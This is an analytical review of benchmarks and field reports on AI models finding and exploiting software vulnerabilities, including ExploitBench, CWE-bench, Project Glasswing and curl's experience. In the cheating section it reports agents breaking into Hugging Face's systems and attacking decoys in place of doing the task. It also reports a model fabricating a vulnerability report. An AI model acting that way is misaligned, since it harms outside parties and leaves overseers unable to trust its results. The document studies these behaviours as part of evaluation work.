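Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, all within six hours and for about $2,200 in total. It turned eight flaws into full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 crashed Windows with 15 flaws and came close to a full exploit several times, but only Mythos Preview completed any. A test that counted only crashes would have found little difference between the two models.

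Xiao and colleagues' case against Microsoft's exploitability ratings rests mostly on crashes. Of the 18 crashes, 13 came from the 14 lower-rated flaws and five from the other seven, so the lower-rated flaws were, if anything, easier to crash. But the ratings are about exploitation, so crashes don't test them very well. A full exploit for a flaw rated "unlikely" is better evidence, but there is only one.

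The study leaves out much of what a real attack requires. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine on its own. In the full browser, code that breaks out of the engine still runs inside another sandbox, so an attacker would usually need a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. The Windows flaws only help someone who can already run programs on the machine. The agents didn't have to choose victims, deliver the exploit or avoid detection. Anthropic also turned its safeguards off, so the results for its public models don't show what an ordinary customer could get from them.

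Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with no specialised expertise could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. Their results support this conclusion better on cost and speed than on expertise, because no novices took part. Security researchers built the test environment, ran the comparison tools in advance and wrote the programs that showed the agents whether an attempt had worked. An attacker would need to obtain or build a similar setup, perhaps with a model's help.

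### Setting up the target

All the tests since CyberGym supply the agent with a working copy of the vulnerable software. The system in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead started with a CVE number and whatever public information it could gather. It had to install the right version of the software, get it running, trigger the flaw and produce evidence that others could check.

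The system reproduced 59% of the web flaws and 44% of the others in a set of 200 that He and colleagues had weighted towards flaws with complicated requirements. An earlier system they cite, CVE-GENIE, reproduced 428 of 841. Both systems failed on a large share of catalogued flaws even with the public records available, though their success rates aren't comparable because they were tested on different flaws. He and colleagues trace many of the web failures to missing preparation, such as not creating the right user accounts before the attack. Liu and colleagues had found similar problems a year earlier.

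This matters a lot to a defender who wants to know whether a new advisory affects the company's systems, and to an attacker who wants to practise on a private copy first, but less to an attacker whose target is already running on the internet.

### Scores from autumn 2026

The ExploitBench results from May were out of date by September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's next flagship model, scored 100%, meaning it used each of the 41 flaws to run its own code. The score is for the version available to vetted security users, not the default version. This and other results, including tests on unknown flaws, led OpenAI to place the model in its highest category of cyber risk.

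Anthropic's September card reports that Mythos 5.1 wrote full exploits in 222 of 410 runs on the same benchmark, or 54%. This result isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 of 41, which is the number of flaws for which at least one of three runs succeeded. The newer figure is the number of successful runs, with five attempts at each flaw in each of two variants. Mythos 5.1's percentage would almost certainly have been higher under the older method.

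On another test, built from flaws in Firefox 147, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. This test is easier than the one with 18 patches because the model is given a collection of crashes that an earlier Claude model found. The test also runs without the browser's outer sandbox and some other defences. Part of the task is to choose the most promising crash, so a model could use the same few flaws repeatedly. The 98% success rate therefore means that Mythos 5.1 nearly always exploited at least one flaw, not that it could exploit 98% of them.

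Anthropic also ran a version of ExploitGym reduced to 869 flaws and found that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5. The model being tested also judged whether it had used the intended flaw. The original paper's checks suggest that such judges are fairly reliable, but using a separate judge would remove the doubt raised by a model grading its own work.

Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards for general release, and none of these scores apply to it. The safeguards consistently detected the test tasks, and when that happens on most of Anthropic's services, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic therefore treats Fable 5.1's cyber ability as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and publishes no separate results. The safeguards have weaknesses, but a score for Mythos 5.1 is still a poor guide to what most customers can do.

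In a newer test, Mythos 5.2, released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with safeguards off, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The article doesn't say whether the models received descriptions of the flaws. That makes the figure hard to interpret, because Fang and colleagues' agent went from one success to 13 when given the descriptions. The test also didn't measure how many of the flaws either model could exploit.

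### Contamination and cheating

Contamination could inflate many of these scores. A published flaw comes with advisories, fixes, discussions and sometimes complete exploits, and a model that saw them in training may do better on old flaws than on flaws patched after its training.

The clearest recent example of a model recalling answers from its training comes from a test of writing secure code rather than exploits. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company, which sells security software, threw out 63 of the model's solutions because the model had remembered the project's real fix. A model that can remember fixes can presumably remember some exploits too.

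ExploitBench has become more exposed to this problem since its release in May 2026. Lee and Brumley published its code, its test environments and full transcripts of the public models' attempts. This lets other researchers check the work, but developers who collect training data from the web may also collect material about the test. OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score enough to build a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws published between June and August 2026. OpenAI says Astra ran its own code on these far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating much less text.

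There is also evidence that recall can't explain every result. In one ExploitBench run, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee, who had privately discussed the model's approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit. The two had dismissed the approach as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about it.

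Wang and colleagues checked CyberGym more systematically. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on flaws published before its training cutoff and 12.1% on later ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 9.7% and 5.6%. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by about two-fifths, which is less reassuring than their conclusion suggests, although at such low rates a few flaws could account for the change. We can infer little from either result about the models of late 2026, which have different training data and solve far more of the tasks.

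Xiao and colleagues' Windows results are among the hardest to attribute to memorization, because of how they chose the flaws. ExploitGym is also partly protected against memorization, because many of its flaws have no complete public exploit and the judge is supposed to reject any run that merely reproduces a known exploit.

A model that has memorised an exploit for a 2024 flaw can still help someone attack a machine that nobody has updated since 2024, so contamination makes no difference to that attacker. It is crucial to a vendor deciding how quickly to ship its next fix, who needs to know whether the model reasoned its way to the exploit or remembered it.

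An agent can also get a high score by cheating. OpenAI reports that agents running ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later recreated the hardest tasks with decoys in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Someone therefore needs to check how an agent got an unusually good result on a difficult task, even when a program has confirmed that the secret is correct.

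In OpenAI's replacement test, that check revealed two previously unreported flaws in V8 rather than cheating. Astra had been given 20 published flaws to exploit, but it found these two along the way and used them in a working exploit. OpenAI was reporting both to V8's maintainers when it published the results.

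## Tests in which the model must find the flaw

A model's search for flaws is harder to score than its attempt to exploit one. In an exploitation test, the researchers choose the flaw, and a program can check whether the agent got in. But suppose researchers know of four flaws in the hypothetical photo viewer, and an agent reports two of them and three others. Its recall, the share of the known flaws that it found, is 50%. The viewer might contain many more flaws, so nobody knows what share of the total the agent found. The three other reports might be new discoveries or mistakes, and someone has to check each one.

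Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-Test* that recall against a list of known flaws is a biased measure. One of their examples is CyberGym, which gives credit only for the recorded flaw, so an agent that finds a different real flaw scores nothing. Such a list probably also favours flaws that older methods could find, since someone had to find each flaw before it could be listed.

Their own test uses no list. They ran a fuzzer on 16 open-source programs and recorded each time an input reached code that no earlier input had reached. An agent gets the source code and has to write an input that reaches the same place. The fuzzer's input, which the agent never sees, proves that the task is possible. In one version the agent works from the code alone, and in another it can ask how close its latest attempt came.

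The best result was from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It passed 55% of the 60 tasks with this feedback and 50% without. The seven models tested in Claude Code averaged 36% with feedback and 19% without. Agents that failed with feedback had usually reached the right function but hadn't worked out the exact conditions for getting further. All seven models are Chinese, so we can infer little from their scores about the newest Claude, GPT or Gemini models. The agent software also made a large difference. Kimi-K2.6 passed 35% of the tasks in Claude Code and 3.7% in another general-purpose tool.

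A model can reach a piece of code without finding a flaw in it, and Shi and colleagues call their measure a proxy. They also gave five models 12 hours on each of 11 programs, with no target, after a fuzzer had run on each for three days. The models found 13 distinct bugs that the researchers confirmed by hand. Some of these may not be vulnerabilities, because the models were looking for hangs and wrong behaviour as well as crashes.

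Models that reached more new code tended to find more bugs overall, but not on every program. On CPython, the standard implementation of Python, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the most new code but found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview reached about a third less and found two. Reaching obscure code helps an agent find flaws, but the agent also has to notice that something there is wrong.

### Known flaws with the description withheld

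Most discovery tests still use lists of flaws. The easiest way to make such a list is to take published flaws and not tell the model about them, as CVE-Bench does in its "zero-day" setting. Zhu and colleagues ran three agent systems, all using GPT-4o, on CVE-Bench's 40 web applications in early 2025. The best system broke into 13% of the applications in that setting, with five attempts at each. When the systems were given descriptions of the flaws, the best result was 25% according to the paper's results section but 13% according to its introduction.

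GPT-4o is long out of date, but the scoring method is still interesting. An agent succeeds, whichever flaw it uses, if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator. In a payroll application, one agent missed the listed flaw and got in through an easier one in the login form. The same agent system did better without the descriptions than with them, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to such easier flaws.

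This scoring answers Shi and colleagues' objection because it counts unlisted flaws. But an agent can then succeed without finding the listed flaw, and the flaw it uses may have been public for years. Some successes also relied on older tools. In another of the three systems, 68% of successes without a description were database break-ins, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to an existing automatic scanner that the agent could run. Even the low scores may have been too high. In a forum post, Sayler quotes a paper on test design whose checklist reduced the overestimation of performance on CVE-Bench by 33%.

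Scores on withheld flaws have risen a great deal since then. *Antiproof* (July 2026) describes a system that uses language models to build flaw detectors. The system detected 44 of 46 BountyBench flaws (96%), compared with 20% for the best earlier result that its developers knew of. That figure measures recall, so it doesn't account for false alarms. The flaws had also been public for at least a year, so some of the models may have been trained on text about them.

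Each month, mufeedvh's *N-Day-Bench* takes recent flaws from security advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub, in an attempt to avoid flaws already in the models' training data. The model being tested gets the code as it stood just before the fix, a hint about where the flaw has its effect, and 24 commands to explore the code. One AI model writes the answer key from the advisory, and another grades the tested model's report.

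The run of 13 April 2026 drew 47 usable cases from 1,000 advisories, according to AI Beat (2026). GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100, GLM-5.1 80.1, Claude Opus 4.6 80.0 and Kimi K2.5 77.2. These are the grader's marks, not the percentage of flaws found, and the grader made serious mistakes. Readers on the forum Hacker News checked some of the published transcripts. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 never found the file it was meant to examine, made up a report and was graded "excellent". In another, GLM-5.1 scored 93 for describing a fault that the code didn't have.

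Every case contained a flaw, so a model that always reported one was not penalized. mufeedvh agreed to count false alarms starting with the next run. With so few cases and such a lenient grader, the differences between these models mean very little. The hint also narrows the models' search.

It isn't clear how much memorisation inflates scores on older flaws. *JavaVulBench* (2026) tests models on flaws in Java code and reports separate results for those published after each model's training cutoff. The four strongest models did better on these newer flaws than on the whole set, the reverse of what memorisation alone would produce. The paper suggests that the older flaws were harder. If so, memorisation might still have raised scores on them, but their difficulty would hide the effect.

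SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test on smart contracts, does much more to rule out memory. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues used 12 attacks on real contracts, all reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model tested. A model had eight attempts to find the flaw in each contract and use it to steal the contract's funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, for a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

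The dollar totals depend heavily on a few valuable contracts. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited one called Truebit, and only Mythos Preview exploited one called Makina. Mythos Preview's 12 out of 12 is more informative than the dollar totals because the model could not have read about these attacks.

That comes close to showing an ability to find unknown flaws, but Cheng and colleagues chose contracts that attackers had already robbed, so there was always a profitable flaw to find. As in every test built on withheld flaws, the model never had to decide when to give up on code that had none.

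Such tests also can't include a flaw that everyone has missed. *HoF-Bench* (2026) partly corrects for the limits of older methods by using flaws that AI systems discovered and checking whether other scanners can find them again. It distinguishes this from a census of what AI systems are finding in practice.

### Flaws planted for the test

Researchers can avoid published answers by putting a new flaw into real software. *ZeroDayBench* (2026) did this with 22 critical flaws in open-source projects, and gave the agents five different levels of information. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, all now old models, had to find and repair the flaws. The paper concludes that such models were "not yet capable of autonomously solving our tasks".

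*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models on a similar job in November. Its 250 tasks cover 185 kinds of weakness in eight programming languages. Each agent gets a project with planted flaws and a description of the attacks the project should withstand, but is not told what the flaws are, where they are or how many there are. It has an hour, without internet access, to repair the code. The repaired program must block the researchers' exploits and still do everything it did before.

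| Model | Passed per attempt | Passed at least once in four attempts | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

Of the 250 tasks, 230 were solved by at least one of the 11 models. The tasks differ from ZeroDayBench's, so comparing the two papers can't show exactly how much models improved in between, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to fully explain a change from failing at such work to succeeding about two-thirds of the time. The DeepSeek model cost only four cents an attempt, so a small project could afford to run it on every new version of its code, and so could anyone else who had a copy of the code.

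These scores probably understate how often the models found the flaws. An agent that finds the flaw still fails if it repairs it badly, breaks another feature or fixes only one of several vulnerable places. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also count a refusal as a failure. The 11 models don't include any of Anthropic's Mythos models, which have scored highest in the company's other tests of this kind.

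The researchers published 100 of the tasks and kept 150 private. Opus 5.5 scored 67.2% on the public tasks and 67.0% on the private ones. Because the public tasks were also new, the similar scores for now mostly show that the two sets are about equally hard. The comparison will become more useful for detecting memorisation as later models train on data that may include the public tasks.

A model that passes has found and fixed a flaw that nobody had written about, which a test on old CVE entries can't show. My main doubt is that the flaws may be too easy to spot, and there is some reason to suspect this because they were planted.

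Unlike a planted flaw, a natural flaw in well-known software has survived years of review and fuzzing. The model may also have seen the original project in training and notice which lines have changed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made sure that the published patch for each project's old flaw doesn't pass, but a model could still use its memory of the original code to spot the changed lines.

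### Open searches of current software

The most direct test is to give an agent current software and see what flaws it finds. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model can't be remembering a flaw nobody had reported, because that flaw can't have been in its training data. The model may have seen the same mistake in other programs, but human experts rely on that kind of experience too.

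The drawback of testing agents on current programs is that failures are hard to interpret. If an agent finds nothing, the agent may be weak or the program may have no flaws, whereas researchers who use a planted flaw know when the agent has missed something.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test has this problem on a large scale. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, so many of their easy crashes are already gone. Anthropic runs its models on about 1,000 of these projects, through roughly 7,000 entry points, and grades the worst crash a model produces on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

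In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported results from running each model once per entry point. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the first step in 150 to 175 cases and the second in about 100, but the third only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the first two steps and a few at the third and fourth. It reached the fifth step on ten programs, all fully patched.

Those 595 crashes came from less than 9% of the entry points. Nobody can say whether that is a high or low share of what was there to find, since most entry points may not lead to a flaw. Several crashes can also have the same cause, so there may be fewer than 595 distinct flaws. The comparison between models is sounder, because they all searched the same code. The ten cases of full control are the most impressive result, and we can judge them without knowing how many flaws exist.

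In July, Quartz (2026) reported much higher detection rates, 79.4% for Opus 5 and 80% for Mythos 5. It also reported that Opus 5 produced four working exploits and Mythos 5 produced 13. The security company NeuralTrust describes the 79.4% as the share of targets on which Opus 5 scored above zero, and gives 38.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic seems to have changed either the targets or the way it counts them, so the rise from 9% to 80% does not measure progress since April.

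In the July figures, Opus 5 found flaws in about twice as many targets as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had not trained Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks. By September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on this test.

Some of the best evidence of discovery comes from finds that the researchers weren't looking for. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on attacking 15 web applications containing 110 listed flaws. Of these, 56 were public, 36 were planted, and 18 were what the paper classes as zero-days, which the researchers had reported to the developers. The agents got a web address but no source code. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the listed flaws in an average attempt and 28.2% over three attempts, compared with 14.5% and 26.4% for Claude Opus 4.7.

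Finding the right page was a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5's average roughly doubled, to 33%, when the researchers told it which pages had flaws and of what type. It found 35% of the flaws that were two steps into an application and 11% of those that were six steps in. Of the 31 flaws it found across three attempts, 14 turned up in only one attempt, so a single unsuccessful search is poor evidence that an application is safe.

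CVE-Bench gives credit for any way of breaking in, but this test gives credit only if the agent attacked the listed page. The agents also found several other flaws, which didn't count. Some were old public flaws that the researchers hadn't listed. Others were new, and Liu, Dai and colleagues confirmed these by hand. GPT-5.5 found one of the new flaws in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI workflows. It let an attacker write files outside the permitted folder. This find is better evidence of an ability to find unknown flaws than most of the finds that counted.

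Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes similar finds by a later model, which discovered several new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices while attempting other tasks. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them, so the ability was not new with GPT-5.6 Sol.

These incidental finds don't show what a deliberate search can achieve. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) tested such a search on Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. They built an agent called SLYP with tools for reading and debugging compiled programs. On 20 Windows components, SLYP identified all 64 vulnerable functions on the researchers' list. In their default form, OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Claude Code found 49. The best conventional analysis program found at most 35, along with many false alarms.

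Confirming the flaws was harder. SLYP produced a crash that proved the flaw in 67.5% of cases, while Codex and Claude Code produced no such crashes until the researchers gave them SLYP's tools. A team that tested only the default versions of those two agents would have concluded that they could suspect flaws in Windows but not prove them.

SLYP also found 39 zero-days, 31 in Windows services and eight in kernel drivers, and the researchers reported them all to Microsoft. So far, 23 have CVE numbers, and the reports have earned $203,000 in rewards. This is stronger evidence than any score in the other tests, because a vendor has little reason to pay for a flaw that isn't real or that it already knows about.

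The model's share of the credit is less certain. Lee, Kim and Zhang wrote more than 28,000 lines of software for SLYP, chose components that attackers value, and told the agent what class of flaw to look for. Their results show what experts can find with a capable agent, and a novice with the same model might find much less. The 39 finds also don't show how many flaws SLYP missed in the same code.

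## Field reports of flaws found with AI

When an AI agent finds a flaw in software that people use, the software's maintainers judge whether the report is right, how serious the flaw is and whether to fix it. Their verdicts take weeks or months, but they are better evidence than a score on a test, where the researchers decide what counts as success. Most of the large counts in the news are of flaws that no maintainer has judged yet.

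### From one flaw to hundreds

In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent from Project Zero and Google DeepMind, had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a small database program in most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they learned of it, before it reached an official release. Google had given the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes. Google's researchers then ran a fuzzer on the same code for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw.

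In August 2025, the US military research agency DARPA concluded its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that search and repair code without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in open-source programs. The finalists' systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

AISLE, which sells AI security tools, found all 12 of the flaws that OpenSSL's maintainers published in January 2026. The maintainers rated one high severity, one moderate and ten low. A month later, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. The two counts are not directly comparable, because OpenSSL's maintainers had already confirmed, rated and fixed their 12, while Anthropic was still sorting and reporting its finds.

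### What a count can include

Suppose an agent reads the source code of the hypothetical photo viewer and reports ten missing checks. All ten are candidates, meaning possible flaws that nobody has confirmed. A tester confirms that eight of the checks are missing, so there are eight valid bugs. Five of these affect only a settings file that nobody but the user can edit, so an attacker can't use them. The other three are vulnerabilities because a stranger's picture can trigger them. The operating system's defences limit two of them to a crash, which leaves one exploitable vulnerability. All three count as fixed once the maintainers release a corrected version, though users stay exposed until they install it.

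A company could truthfully announce the same results as ten findings, eight bugs, three vulnerabilities or one exploitable vulnerability. People disagree most about which bugs count as vulnerabilities, because that depends on what the project promises to protect against. Maintainers usually know this better than an outside tester. They may also already know about some of the flaws, so a real vulnerability isn't necessarily novel.

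### Project Glasswing

Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, on 7 April 2026, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 11 other large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. About 150 more organisations joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

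Anthropic described three finds at the launch. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a set of flaws in Linux that the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these before the announcement. The examples are good evidence that the model can find flaws that people and fuzzers have missed, but they are weak evidence of what a typical finding is like, because companies choose their best cases for a launch.

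On 22 May Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software in the first month. It gave few details because most of the flaws were still unfixed and describing them could have helped attackers, so outsiders can't check the total. The networking company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

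The most solid partner result comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, though the two searches probably also differed in effort, so the change of model probably doesn't account for the whole increase. But Mozilla's own developers judged these flaws worth fixing, which makes them stronger evidence than a much larger number of unconfirmed candidates.

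Nobody has published how many of the 271 flaws an attacker could have exploited. In Xiao and colleagues' test, Mythos Preview exploited eight of 18 known Firefox flaws without the browser's outer sandbox. Those were different flaws, so the same fraction may not apply, but a total of 271 flaws does not mean an attacker had 271 ways to take over a computer.

### How 23,019 candidates became "nearly 3,900" flaws

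Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It published the results of that search in more detail.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those, valid | 1,587 |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

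Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic's staff did the rest. They rejected 165 of the 1,752 findings they checked and rated another 493 lower than the model had. That left 1,094, or 62.4%. Applying that percentage to all 6,202 findings gives about 3,870, which Anthropic rounded to "nearly 3,900".

When Anthropic made this projection, nobody had checked 4,450 of the 6,202 findings. The projection assumes that these would be confirmed at the same rate as the 1,752 checked findings, which would be reasonable if Anthropic had chosen the 1,752 at random. Anthropic hasn't said that it did, and its stated policy is to give priority to the most severe findings. If the firms received the clearest or most alarming cases first, the rest will have a lower confirmation rate. If that rate were half as high, the total would be about 2,500.

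The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, and some of those are presumably more severe than their ratings indicate. The estimate of 3,900 is plausible, but people had confirmed only 1,094.

The 1,094 "true positives" include flaws that someone had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). A maintainer might decline to fix a bug if, for instance, an attacker could never reach the faulty code.

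### Checking the public ledger

Anthropic publishes totals for its open-source search on a dashboard. It also keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. At first, the entry contains little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the full report. Anthropic releases the report after the disclosure period, and outsiders can then recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. The dates on the entries come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than an entry's first appearance, so a hash proves only that Anthropic had the finding by the time it published the entry.

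In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and advertises it below the article. Anthropic had listed 2,736 of 26,153 findings. It had marked 202 of these as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates. Maintainers had received another 2,096, with no fix recorded, and Anthropic had yet to report the remaining 191.

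After Anthropic's 2 November update, Garrity repeated the exercise in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table shows the two readings alongside the number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard.

| | September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Entries marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
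| Patches counted on the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Entries marked withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Entries marked duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |

VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, checked these numbers against Anthropic's figures and found that VulnCheck had copied them correctly. However, 217 counts only the entries with the status "fixed". The dashboard's total of 629 covers every reported finding that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they answered the report. In the two months for which VulnCheck counted 15 new fixes, that total rose by 208. Outsiders can't yet check many of these patches because Anthropic withholds the project's name until the disclosure period ends.

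The patch rate also shouldn't be calculated from the 37,966, because that number includes flaws that maintainers haven't been told about. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects by 2 November, and maintainers had patched about 12% of them. The share in May was 6%, based on 1,596 reports, a figure quoted in a message by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and 97 patches, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Maintainers are fixing far more than VulnCheck's figures suggest, but most of the reports they have received are still open.

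Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own, and normally marks a flaw that was already known as withdrawn. (It also withdraws an entry when an edit to the report changes the hash.) The glossary therefore doesn't support VulnCheck's view that the jump in duplicates is a sign of other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Other people do sometimes find a flaw first, but the number of duplicates doesn't measure how often.

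The duplicates are still a problem for the people who received them. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly to maintainers who had asked for them (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In November, the dashboard showed 3,225 such reports. Anthropic explains that it had stopped counting the many duplicates it found, along with some withdrawn findings. The drop of roughly 1,700 is close to the rise in duplicates in the ledger. If the two correspond, about a third of the unchecked reports repeated others, and some maintainers must have spent time discovering that.

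In the latest count, the outside firms had found 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be valid, or 94.2%. That rate is impressive, but it covers only 17% of the candidates. It also excludes most of what maintainers receive, because 3,225 reports, nearly two-thirds of the total, went directly to them without a firm's review. The firms have confirmed about 4,000 more findings than Anthropic has reported through them. Some of those are repeats, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has many real bugs it hasn't had the capacity to report.

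Anthropic does not publish how many of the findings are exploitable. The closest measure of how many were accepted as vulnerabilities is the number of advisories. By November, maintainers and others had issued 733 identifiers for the findings, made up of 230 CVE numbers and 503 identifiers from GitHub's advisory system. This total is not an exact count of flaws, because one flaw can have both kinds of identifier and some fixes are released without either.

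VulnCheck keeps a list of CVE entries that credit Anthropic, including for work outside Glasswing. The list had 442 entries by November, about 0.5% of all CVE entries published in 2026. In April, a similar VulnCheck search found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic, of which 40 credited its researchers and only one named Glasswing. Anyone can check these counts, but they omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. Mozilla often puts many memory bugs under one CVE number, so hundreds of Firefox fixes can add little to the total.

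Attackers have exploited two of the 442 flaws, which VulnCheck treats as evidence against the danger Anthropic described at the launch. VulnCheck's usual exploitation rate of 1.4% would give about six. But many of the entries are recent, so attackers have had little time to use them, and a programme that got flaws fixed before attackers learned of them would also produce a low number. The count is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the flaws would have been if an attacker had found them first.

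### Severity ratings by Claude and by people

Anthropic's ledger can list three severity ratings for a flaw, one each from Claude, an outside firm and the maintainers. In September, Garrity compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for the findings that had both. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

Garrity doesn't give the number of findings behind these percentages. It can't have been large, because few maintainers had published a rating by then, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. Garrity suspects that Claude makes a generic judgement when it has no expert instructions on how to rate flaws. Anthropic's similar explanation is that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. In disputes, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainers' rating.

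The outside firms agree with Claude much more often. Anthropic's November comparison covers 1,868 findings, and the firm gave the same severity rating as Claude for 88% of them. The firm's rating was lower in 169 cases and higher in 56. Of the findings Claude rated high or critical, the firms kept 96% in those two classes. The comparable figure for valid findings in May was 69%.

Claude may have become better at rating flaws since May, but selection probably accounts for much of the change. The November comparison includes only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic puts the most severe ones forward first. Anthropic would have been less likely to report a "critical" flaw that a firm had judged minor, so the comparison would tend to leave such flaws out. The May figures are a better guide to the model's raw ratings because they cover everything that people had checked in the high and critical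 classes.

A finder's ratings are therefore early estimates, useful for deciding what to check first. If a company announces a thousand high or critical flaws based only on its model's ratings, Garrity's figures suggest that maintainers might agree with roughly half of those ratings. That assumes the flaws are like the ones that already have advisories, which are real vulnerabilities by definition. The share would be lower for a list of unchecked candidates, since some may not be real vulnerabilities.

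### What happened at curl

Curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has written in unusual detail about receiving AI reports.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the curl team's first encounter with Anthropic's model on 11 May. The team received five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of work, they agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. In a passage that bubbles.town reproduces, Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

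Five findings are too few to measure an error rate, and other AI tools had already searched curl, so the easier flaws were probably gone. The search that produced the five findings also missed some flaws. AISLE (2026) reports that Stenberg's post prompted a wave of research, and that curl's June release fixed 18 catalogued flaws, more than any previous release. AISLE had found six of them, including the oldest flaw ever reported in curl.

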